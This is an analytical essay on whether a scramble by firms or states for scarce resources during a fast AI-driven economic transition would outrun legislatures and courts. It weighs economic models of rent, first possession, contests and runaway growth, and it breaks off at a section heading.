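# Whether a race for lasting resources during the AI transition would outrun governments and laws

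## The argument and its premises

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems and robots take over most of the work that people now do. Many AI researchers expect it to make labour cheap and economic growth much faster than today's. Income would then shift towards the owners of things that machines cannot quickly make more of, such as land, mineral deposits, sites with a large power supply and orbits around the Earth. One worry is that firms or states might divide these things among themselves before any legislature, regulator or court had decided how people ought to share them.

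Suppose that economic output doubles every year, and that one company has robots that can build a solar farm and a data centre in a few weeks. The company buys most of the flat, sunny land near a region's power lines while that land still sells at farm prices. Legislators notice a year later and take three more years to hold hearings and pass a bill, by which time the economy is sixteen times its former size. The company has meanwhile built on the land, borrowed against it and become the region's largest taxpayer. The new law can govern later purchases, but little land of this kind is left to buy.

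Written out in steps, the argument behind this picture is:

1. AI and robots bring explosive growth, which means growth many times faster than today's, with output doubling in a few years or less.
2. Durable resources gain value as a result. A durable resource is something productive that lasts, that nobody can quickly multiply, and that its holder can keep others from using.
3. The gain goes to whoever secures the resource first, so each party hurries. A contest of this kind is a wealth race.
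4. Legislatures, regulators and courts take years to respond.
5. Nobody can later undo the early holdings by ordinary political or economic means. This condition is called lock-in.

Therefore governments cannot keep pace.

"Cannot keep pace" can mean two things. The weak conclusion is that the regulatory lag, the time between a change in the world and an enforced rule that addresses it, will outlast the race. Premises 1 and 4 are almost enough to establish this. The strong conclusion is that the lag determines who holds wealth and power afterwards, which requires all five premises. For example, premise 3 fails if landowners see the boom coming and raise their prices to match, because the gain then goes to the sellers and buyers get nothing by hurrying. If early holdings are not permanent, a legislature that acts ten years late can still tax the land, since land cannot be moved.

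No single text seems to state the whole argument. The version above combines claims from several authors, some of whom would probably reject the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the price of labour will fall toward zero and that the world will change so fast that only an equally drastic change in policy could distribute the new wealth. He proposes taxing capital instead of labour, which is hard to reconcile with premise 5 unless the tax comes before the lock-in. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who writes on AI policy, expects AI to disrupt work "on a timescale far too short for society to adjust", which is close to premise 4. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes AI as an accelerated reallocation of capital, energy, natural resources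 and political power, but treats the outcome as open and dependent on institutions.

### Why law might be late

Premise 4 is the oldest part of the argument. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term cultural lag for the interval between a change in material conditions, such as new machines, and the change in customs and laws that fits them. His main example was industrial accidents. He estimated that American industry was injuring enough workers to need a compensation system by some time between 1850 and 1870, but the country did not have one until about 1915. Most of that delay came before any state had a working law. Once the first state laws came into force after 1910, they spread to 42 of the 48 states in little more than a decade. Ogburn attributed the delay partly to mechanical causes (most state legislatures met only every two years) and partly to politics, because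 one class of people needed the change but society as a whole had to make it, and other classes would bear some of the cost.

Ogburn's shorter example, forestry, is closer to a race for resources. He thought the United States should have begun conserving its forests on a large scale around 1875, but he found no serious conservation policy before 1904. In the meantime, loggers cut down the forests of the Great Lakes region. A late conservation law does much less for a forest that is already gone than a late compensation law does for workers, since it still protects the next worker. The delay in forestry therefore supports something closer to the strong conclusion, while the delay in compensation supports only the weak one.

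David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason why waiting might make a technology harder to control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), by Genus and Stirling, quotes his 1980 statement of the dilemma. People can still control a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a technology policy blog, calls this in a sense a restatement of the claim that law moves too slowly. But the dilemma seems to involve more than speed, because even a legislature that could pass a bill overnight would not know what to write in it while the technology was young.

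The claim that technology changes faster than the law and norms that govern it is known as the pacing problem. In "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law", a chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, with legislation gridlocked, regulation ossified and courts moving very slowly. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others under none. One of his examples is air pollution. The US Congress tied its requirements for meeting the ozone standard to the standard then in force and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. The fault in that case was failing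 to allow for change, which is slightly different from being slow.

Governments may also be slow partly by choice, and faster procedures would not make a reluctant government regulate. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lists governments' reaction times as one reason why law trails AI, and some governments' reluctance to regulate it as another.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He grants that the tension Collingridge described is real and widespread, but argues that experience refutes the extreme version, in which control always fails. Regulators usually start late and more or less catch up, as they did when they began cleaning up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Parson counts this as success only if the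 delay doesn't lead to sudden environmental collapse or irreversible damage.

The work of Ogburn, Marchant and Parson makes it very likely that law would be late in a fast AI transition, though Parson's record suggests that lateness is often survivable. For wealth too, the strong conclusion depends on whether a later rule could still correct the effects of early ownership, as it can reduce exhaust fumes, or would come too late, as it does for a felled forest. These writers don't settle this, because they wrote mainly about the harms of technologies and hardly at all about who ends up owning what. There is some reason to expect ownership to be the harder case. Parson observes that a technology gathers constituencies with an interest in its continued use, which then obstruct control. The owner of a site has such an interest from the day of purchase, and usually a legal title as well.

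### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) connect the slowness of law to AI and resources. William MacAskill is a philosopher, and the paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition. They mainly argue that AI able to do human researchers' work would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that robots would then let industrial output double every few years or even months. Some other forecasts are far lower. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) found estimates ranging from marginal effects on output to explosive growth.

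To convey what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They then speed up political events to match. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in under eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had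 to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

The argument depends on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which research speeds up more than people and institutions do. If everything sped up equally, the speed would not matter, because the same events would just happen sooner. But people do not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster because their laboratories do, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an equivalent scenario in which the last century takes its actual length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

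MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a fixed schedule is the approval of COVID vaccines in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, despite the emergency and efforts to hurry. One possible cause is a rule that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If the rest of the world moved ten times faster and the notice period stayed the same, a month's wait would cover as much change as ten months do now. This is roughly what they mean when they write that a technological explosion would intensify the pacing problem tenfold. The figure assumes that AI doesn't speed up the law at all. They allow that very capable AI advisers might help significantly, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast the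 law could move.

The thought experiment shows clearly why a gap in speeds matters, but it assumes that the gap exists. It also relies on the examples of a war and a nuclear stand-off, where an opponent sets the deadline and a wrong decision may be irreversible. A scramble for land doesn't inherently have such a deadline. If premise 5 is false, legislators who don't act during the scramble can still legislate about the land afterwards.

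### What a first mover could take

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a temporary lead could become permanent, and they list ways a country or company at the technological frontier might achieve this. It could secure critical materials, such as rare earth minerals and the inputs for semiconductors. It could obtain the best sites for generating power by buying land or signing exclusive deals before others saw why the sites mattered. It could build solar farms on the high seas or in space, which would give it a physical presence that others would find hard to challenge, even if its legal position were doubtful. It could file patents on an unprecedented scale. It could also shape national and international regulation while it still had the influence to do so.

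The law applies to these moves in different ways. Most minerals and power sites already have owners, so a first mover has to buy them under existing rules, and the complaint would be that those rules fit the new situation badly. Patents exist only because states grant them, and a state can change the terms. On the high seas and in space there may be nobody to buy from, and a newcomer would probably appeal to something like first possession, the rule that the first to take or use an unowned thing acquires a right to it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) illustrates the drawback of that rule with two riders who race to claim the same tract of land, which wastes the slower rider's effort. The rule can still be efficient if bringing the land into use is worth more than the wasted effort, but efficiency in this sense does not settle whether the faster rider ought to end up with everything.

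MacAskill and Moorhouse use a historical case and some arithmetic to argue that early gains could be permanent. The case is Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land, despite later upheavals. This is only one case, and their own account of the last hundred years includes the dissolution of the European colonial empires, whose gains did not last.

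When growth keeps accelerating, the ratio between a leader's output and a follower's increases. Suppose two countries are on the same path, one of them a year ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. If growth accelerates until output doubles every six months, the same one-year lead gives the leader four times as much. The ratio increases even though the follower does everything the leader did a year later. This supports lock-in only while the acceleration lasts. It depends on the size of whole economies, so it would happen even if nobody had seized any sites.

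Another argument for the strong conclusion concerns the lawmakers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, raises the possibility that rapid change would temporarily give political elites much more actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. Companies could do something similar by shaping regulation, the last item on the first-mover list. Delay would then also matter because the people who gained from it might control the legislature by the time it was ready to act. Ordinary citizens would have less bargaining power because, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out, they would no longer be essential to the creation of wealth. This argument doesn't require property to be hard to redistribute in principle, only that those able to redistribute it would no longer want to.

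MacAskill and Moorhouse support premise 2 less than the first-mover list suggests. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that shortages of material are unlikely to hold industry back for long, because people have used only a tiny fraction of the Earth's accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminium and silicon, the main semiconductor material. If supply is that ample, a company that bought up silicon deposits would gain very little, so the worry has to rest on resources without large untouched reserves.

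## Which resources stay scarce when machines do the work

Premise 2 says that durable resources gain value, but not everything that lasts is a durable resource. To count as one, a thing has to pass four tests:

1. It lasts through many years of use.
2. Its supply grows slowly, even when the price rises.
3. Its holder can keep others from using it.
4. Production needs it, so a firm without it has to pay much more or make much less.

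The argument applies only to resources that are durable, slow to supply, excludable and necessary for production. If a resource wears out or rivals can soon produce it themselves, its first owner gains only a short advantage. An owner who cannot exclude others cannot charge for it, and nobody hurries to buy a resource that production doesn't require. Whether supply is slow depends on how fast the economy grows. Waiting ten years for a transmission line is a modest delay when output doubles every 25 years, but an economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in that time.

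Farmland lasts, nobody can make much more of it, and owners can fence it. But a machine economy may not need it, since robots don't need food. Its value would depend on how many solar panels, factories and data centres people wanted to put on it, and most of it is cheap now. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They think a cheap house is a much worse holding than land, because most of its price reflects the building or its nearness to other people, and they expect both to matter less after automation.

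A site with a grid connection does better on the fourth test. According to an opinion article in Fair Observer, an online magazine, permitted land near transmission lines is in fixed supply, and a county can receive only so much reliable power before its transmission system needs a decade of upgrades. Such a site passes all four tests for that decade, unless firms can generate their own power cheaply elsewhere.

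A copper deposit is exclusive and useful, but mining uses it up, and higher prices lead people to use lower-grade ores, scrap and substitutes such as aluminium. A working mine may be a better holding than a deposit, because a new mine can take more than ten years to open. An orbital slot, a position above the equator where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground, outlasts any satellite in it. Radio interference limits how many satellites can share that orbit, and international registration keeps others out of a slot, but AI production hardly needs these slots today.

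AI chips fail the first two tests, even though firms compete hard for them. They wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and Trammell and Patel expect equipment to become obsolete sooner as technology advances faster. Factories can also make more chips. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work people do), Korinek and Suh (2024) therefore count chips and chip factories as reproducible capital, but certain rare earth minerals used in chips as irreproducible. They note that the reproducible capital may still be a bottleneck in the short term.

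Patents, model weights and company shares are scarce because of law or secrecy. A patent usually expires twenty years after filing. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, those twenty years would bring two centuries' worth of technological change, so most inventions would become worthless long before their patents expired. Model weights, the numbers inside an AI model that are set during training, cost a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy, so their owner has to guard them. Even then, a better model can make them obsolete within months.

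A share is a claim on the inputs to production rather than an input itself. Equitable Growth's *After Piketty* similarly describes wealth in general as a claim on future resources that comes from buying durable property rights. A company's shares are therefore about as durable as its assets and its ability to acquire new ones.

### Rent and cheap labour

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. David Ricardo gave the classic account in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital. While the best grade is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population pushes farmers onto the second grade, owners of first-grade land can charge a rent of ten quarters, because a farmer who pays it does as well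 as one who uses second-grade land for free. When farmers move onto the third grade, the rent rises to twenty quarters on the first grade and ten on the second, though the owners have done nothing in the meantime.

Cheap labour can raise rent in a similar way. Suppose a site produces goods worth $1,000 a year and costs $900 a year in labour to run. A tenant would pay up to $100 a year in rent. If robots cut the labour bill to $90 and the price of the goods stays the same, rival tenants would bid the rent up to $910.

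But the price of a site may fall. If there are many similar sites, everybody's costs fall together, and competition passes most of the saving on to customers. Ricardo also saw that better farming could lower rents. If an improvement lets the two best grades of land feed everyone, farmers abandon the third, and the advantage of owning the best land shrinks. AI could create new demand for sites, but it could also find ways to manage with fewer.

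### A worked example

The balance depends largely on how easily production can use more labour in place of the fixed resource. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Firms switch away from the scarcer input when the elasticity is high, but end up paying a lot for it when the elasticity is low because they cannot easily do without it. Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that when capital and labour are easy to substitute, the return on either one falls more slowly than its quantity rises.

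Suppose output Y comes from effective labour L, meaning all work by people and machines, and a fixed resource R, according to the formula

Y = [0.9 L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. (For σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = L^0.9 × R^0.1.) All three quantities start at 1, and the resource starts with 10% of income. Machines then raise L to 100 while R stays at 1. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the rent on the resource is 0.1 × Y^(1/σ).

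For σ = 0.5 the exponents inside the bracket equal −1, so output is 1/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 9.2. The rent is 0.1 × 9.2², or about 8.4, which is 84 times the original 0.1 and 92% of all income. The same steps give the other rows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Resource's share of income | Rent | Total income of labour and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2-fold | 92% | 84-fold | falls by 16% |
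| 1 | 63-fold | 10% | 63-fold | 63-fold |
| 2 | 83-fold | 1% | 9-fold | 91-fold |

Rent rises in every row, so premise 2 is true in this model whatever the elasticity. But who ends up with wealth and power depends on each group's share of the economy. With an elasticity of 2, resource owners become nine times richer while the economy grows 83-fold, and the owners of the machines gain far more. People racing for land would then be competing for a shrinking share of the economy.

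The first row is the worrying case for land, but it fits badly with premise 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output in this example can never exceed ten times its starting level, a little over three doublings, however many robots are built. A resource that gave its owners nearly all income would also end explosive growth early, unless technology made each unit more productive or brought more of it into use. So premises 1 and 2 can both hold in their strong forms, but perhaps only briefly.

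### What economists of AI expect

Korinek and Suh include a fixed factor, such as land, space, minerals or solar radiation, in a model of automation. They suggest that in the longer term the ultimate scarce resource may be matter or, equivalently, energy. Their formula, which corresponds to the middle row of the table, sets the fixed factor's share in advance (10% in the illustration), so it cannot be used to predict whether that share would rise. Wages in the model can grow forever without a fixed factor, if enough tasks always remain for people. Adding a fixed factor makes the return on new machines fall as they accumulate, so investment eventually stops adding to the stock. Automation then overtakes investment, and wages fall to the return on capital. In the illustration, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks are never automated.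 That version leaves out improvements in technology. In another version, with faster research but no fixed factor, growth becomes explosive and wages rise again. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to operate, but they do not combine them in one model.

In an earlier paper, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) models humans and machines as two populations competing for goods made with resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy, and asks which combinations of the two populations a given supply can sustain. In this model, land matters even to people who never wanted to profit from it, because machines may outbid them for it.

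Trammell and Patel are more doubtful about natural resources, at least for some time. They estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, much less than in the distant past, and they see few signs of a rebound. They presume the share would approach 100% if civilisation neared technological maturity and filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it may stay low for a long time before then. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that poor countries now catch up mainly by putting underused workers to better use, and would lose that route once capital could easily replace labour. While that share stays low, resource wealth would be a weak replacement. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, Trammell and Patel expect it would be a long time before their share of world income exceeded 5%, if it ever did. Foreigners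 also own many of the natural resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The low share is some evidence against the first row of the table. Labour and capital have multiplied many times over while the Earth's surface stayed the same, yet resource owners' share of income fell. An elasticity above one would produce this result, but so would fertiliser, better seeds and more efficient engines, which get more out of each acre and each tonne of fuel. The elasticity therefore remains uncertain. The large literature on substitution between capital and labour does not settle it, because it covers a different pair of inputs.

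Scarcity also depends on demand. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy an automated good that keeps getting cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that is also the raw material for the automated one. People divide whatever they don't spend on the automated good between the other two in constant proportions, so land rent rises with automation only if total spending on the automated good falls. This happens if people soon have enough of the automated good and spend less on it as it gets cheaper, which leaves them more to spend on land. Land rent falls if they instead buy so much more of the automated good that their spending on it rises. That fall is relative to the third good, and a landowner could still afford more of the automated good than before. Song wrote this preprint with extensive help from AI tools, and its proofs still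 await a final manual check, but the spending result follows from the assumptions in a line or two of algebra. The result depends mainly on the assumption of constant proportions, and real buyers may not behave that way.

In the same model, whether computing power keeps earning rent depends on why it is scarce. If the stock of chips is fixed but better technology gets more out of each one, and demand does not grow, the rent on chips falls towards zero. If there is a firm limit on total computing, and demand keeps pressing against it, the rent persists. A limited power supply would impose such a limit, which suggests that a powered site is a better asset than the chips inside it.

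In some work, the lasting scarcity lies in stakes in companies rather than in land, so those stakes would be the important early holdings. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes in its baseline that the owners of AI collect a rent of about an eighth of output. This is more than twice the share that now goes to natural resources, and it could rise if AI companies gained pricing power or displaced the firms that employ people. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest gains to go to young private companies built around AI, whose shares most people cannot buy. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

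Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes how people themselves could remain scarce. If machine-made goods can satisfy people only up to a point, spending may shift towards things they value because a human provides them, such as musical or athletic performances. In the extreme case, nearly all income would go to such performers and little to landowners.

### How close the physical limits are

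MacAskill and Moorhouse give figures that seem to undercut premise 2 altogether. Human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much energy as humans use now, and that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that. The figure for the Earth assumes that all the captured sunlight becomes usable energy. Panels that convert about a fifth of it would need around five times the area, which would still leave most of the planet uncovered.

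This is a good reason to doubt that energy itself would be scarce when the transition begins, but explosive growth would use up the spare capacity quickly. Energy use would grow a hundredfold in less than seven doublings and would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a little over thirteen. If output doubled every year and energy use kept pace, it would reach those levels within seven and fourteen years. Greater efficiency would delay both dates, and slower growth would delay them much more.

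Heat could limit energy use before energy ran out. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, far more than the worst predictions for warming from greenhouse gases. Solar panels cause less of this problem, because much of the energy they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Nobody can own the Earth's capacity to shed heat now, and that would change only if governments limited total heat output and issued tradable rights to produce it.

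The physical scarcities are therefore the Earth's surface, its sunlight, its tolerance for heat, the most useful orbits and perhaps a few minerals. Industry is far from exhausting any of these except some orbits. Most of the scarcities that firms face today have other causes. An acre beside a substation costs far more than an acre of Montana pasture because of its location. Permits and allocated rights limit where anyone may build and, in the dry American West, who may use the water. Chips, mines and transmission lines are scarce because they take years to build.

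Shortages caused by building time would ease as robots built faster. A company with one of the few powered sites could earn a very high rent for some years and then lose most of it. This weakens premise 5 for such holdings, unless the company spends its profits on something longer-lasting. Governments control permits and can issue more of them or attach conditions. Physical limits would last longest, and because they bind later, both legislators and buyers have more time to prepare. Much of the land that might eventually matter still sells for the price of pasture.

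## When buying becomes a race

If pasture is cheap and everyone expects it to stay available, a company can wait to buy until it needs the land, so low prices alone don't cause a race. Premise 3 is that companies and states would not wait, because whoever secured a resource first would get the gain from it.

Most investment is not a race. A bakery earns a return because people want bread, and a rival that opens next year can earn one too. In a speculative bubble people do hurry, but they buy because they expect to resell at a higher price, and what they buy may be useless. In an arms race, each state wants more missiles than its rival, but one state's missiles don't stop the other from building its own, so the contest has no natural end, whereas a wealth race ends when the last site or deposit has an owner. Real episodes can mix these, as when buyers of data-centre land race for sites that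 really will be scarce but still pay too much for them.

### What makes people hurry

A wealth race has three conditions: being first gives title, the title lasts, and waiting costs more than haste.

Being first gives someone ownership only where somebody enforces the claim. The economist David Haddock points out in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) that the Normans knew the Saxons had been in England before them and did not care. He calls first possession "a civilized form of mightiest possession", because it works only under a legal authority strong enough to protect the first claimant. So a race for wealth takes place under law. The worry is that governments would be too slow to replace an old rule and would go on enforcing it. If they stopped enforcing claims altogether, rivals would compete by force, and speed would matter less.

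The essay *on owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive an AI singularity, a period of machine-driven change so fast that nobody can see past it, and blames the opposite view on a lack of imagination. Anyone who shares that doubt has less reason to race for property titles that may soon disappear. But there is an economic case for keeping old titles. Haddock dislikes first possession as a rule for new resources, yet thinks courts should normally enforce existing titles, even where people established them wastefully. The waste has already happened, and owners invest properly only if their title is secure.

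The cost of waiting to buy depends on the chance that somebody else buys first. Suppose a site is worth $10 million more to a company than its price, but the company will not need it for a year, and holding it idle for that year costs $1 million. If the price stays the same, buying now makes sense when the chance of losing the site within the year is above 10%.

Explosive growth would also give companies a reason to wait before buying land. If money spent on robots doubles in a year, idle land has to double in value that year to be as good an investment. Some companies might do better to buy machines first and land later, even if land is much more expensive by then. Fast growth alone is therefore not enough to start a rush for land.

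### Who gets the gain

When a resource already has an owner, a rush to buy it raises its price. Suppose ranchers sell pasture for $1,000 an acre and ten companies each think it will be worth $5,000 as a solar site. Their bids push the price towards $5,000, and the ranchers get most of the $4,000 gain. A company does well only if it buys before the ranchers and its rivals understand what the land is worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse have this case in mind when they suggest that a first mover could obtain power sites before others saw why they mattered. This advantage depends on knowing more than others, and it might not last long if ranchers can consult capable AI advisers.

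Whoever claims an unowned resource has no seller to pay, so they keep the whole gain, minus the money and effort spent getting there first. The same can happen when an owner gives something away first come, first served. One of Haddock's examples is free student tickets for a popular football team, which lead people to queue before dawn. An office that handed out permits or power connections in order of arrival would create the same incentive, even if the land already had an owner.

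A rush for private land enriches its previous owners, who may be thousands of ranchers or a few large landowners, while a rush for unowned resources enriches only those able to take part. In the AI transition, these would probably be the companies and states with the best technology.

### What a race wastes

Economists call it rent dissipation when people spend so much securing a resource that little or none of its rent remains as a gain. Haddock explains it with an example adapted from the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an unclaimed plot in the West, they would earn 200 in some future year t and 10 more in each year after that. The best time to move is year t. But if the plot goes to the first occupier, somebody will move a year early and lose 10 to have everything that follows. Somebody else will then move two years early, and so on.

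If money can earn 10% a year elsewhere, a farmer occupies the plot in year t−10, when it yields only 100. Valued in year t, the extra earnings from the West are worth 1,100, but ten years of losses with interest also come to 1,100, so the new land adds nothing to anyone's wealth. If money could earn 50% a year elsewhere, as it might in a very fast economy, the farmer would arrive only two years early. The race would still consume the whole gain, but claimants would wait until closer to when the land was worth using. Faster growth would also bring that time nearer, so legislators might not get any extra time to prepare.

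The waste is smaller when there are few rivals. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys a standard model in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends (n − 1)V/n². For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 together, while ten spend 9 each, or 90 together. With ten rivals, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it pays 9 for something worth 10 on average. It would do slightly worse if it alone spent 8 or 10.

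These totals measure waste, but the strong conclusion is about who ends up with the resource. Even in the wasteful contest with ten rivals, the winner finishes 91 ahead and each of the others loses 9. If there are two rivals and one can do the same work at a ninth of the other's cost, they also spend 9 each in the same model, only 18 in total, but the lower-cost rival wins nine times out of ten. So a race between a very capable AI company and a much weaker one might waste little and still leave the capable company with nearly everything.

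Real contests often have several stages, as when a developer has to win land, then permits, then power. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, under fairly general assumptions, that expected spending in such contests stays below the value of the prize. But the proof's upper limit on spending rises towards the prize's full value as the shortest route to victory gets longer, so expected spending in a long contest could still come close to that value.

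According to *Original Assignment of Private Property*, a chapter on how unowned things get owners, many economists criticise first possession as inefficient. The chapter cites Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990). Lueck's *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995) distinguishes claims to a whole stock from claims to a flow from it. People waste effort racing to claim a stock, such as a plot of land. If they can claim only a flow, such as the fish they catch, they tend to take too much and damage the stock. Lueck also models ways to avoid these losses and uses them to explain why the law on first possession varies between fields.

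The rush for water rights in the American West may have done little harm. Claimants did not know in advance where best to divert a stream, and each claim gave later claimants more information. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* concludes that there was "no basis for rent dissipation" as long as searching revealed the quality of a site and people recognised one another's claims. In Haddock's farm example, by contrast, everybody knows what the plot will be worth and competes only to claim it first. Sites for solar farms are probably closer to Haddock's example, since anyone can look up sunshine, slope and distance to a power line.

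Haddock describes two ways to stop the race for such a farm. The state could tax Western farms at a rate that rose with their output, though officials would need a lot of information to set the rate. Or it could claim the land and auction it once it became usable. Bidders would then pay the expected gain to the state, and nobody would profit from arriving early. A state strong enough to enforce first possession could probably run an auction too, but it would have to claim the land before the settlers did.

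### How a lead might grow by itself

Being ahead could also matter even if there were no scarce resource to claim. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's output. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, but Davidson expects growth after the AI transition to be superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy could turn its output into more machine labour, which would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

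His equation for such an economy is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Take k = 0.01 and two economies of size 2 and 1. By t = 40 the larger has grown to 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, and the smaller to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The larger economy was twice the size of the smaller one and is now six times the size.

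The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at t = 50, so it can describe growth only until it hits some limit. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 units of time later, reaching the larger one's starting size of 2 at t = 50. The effect is the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's case of a leader one year ahead, except that here the initial difference in size creates the delay.

One of Davidson's four objections is that countries trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if everyone else traded together, their bloc would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would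 give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give roughly that figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to do the missing ones. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut output to a third everywhere, which would leave the leader's share above half. If output then doubled every year, the leader would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that still let it outgrow the others.

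Davidson is least sure of his answer to the objection about copying. Followers can steal or imitate a leader's discoveries instead of making their own, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its companies from selling profitably abroad. Davidson expects a lot of copying by default, because most factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems might guide workers in a German factory as they built better robots, but those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

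The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that part of it could later outgrow them. If 51 out of 100 equals can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing export controls on AI chips. He argues separately that grabbing new resources, mainly in space, could make such a lead permanent. Copying leaves a serious gap in the main argument. The argument is also in some tension with premise 4, because the leader's government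 would have to control technology quickly and thoroughly to win.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also considers how a company could overtake the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then do nearly all of the world's mental work, but it would still need factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much for the company to overtake by buying equipment, so it would have to build equipment that could make more of itself.

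Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of such equipment and nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubles every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else has. At first he thought this speed unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the estimate should start from a more advanced stage, after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software, and that this makes monthly doubling more plausible.

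He calls the whole case plausible but unlikely. The company would also have to fend off governments, which would have strong security reasons to intervene because industrial strength on that scale could become military strength. A government that took two years to respond would be too late, but the company would be very conspicuous during those nine months.

### Frozen shares of wealth

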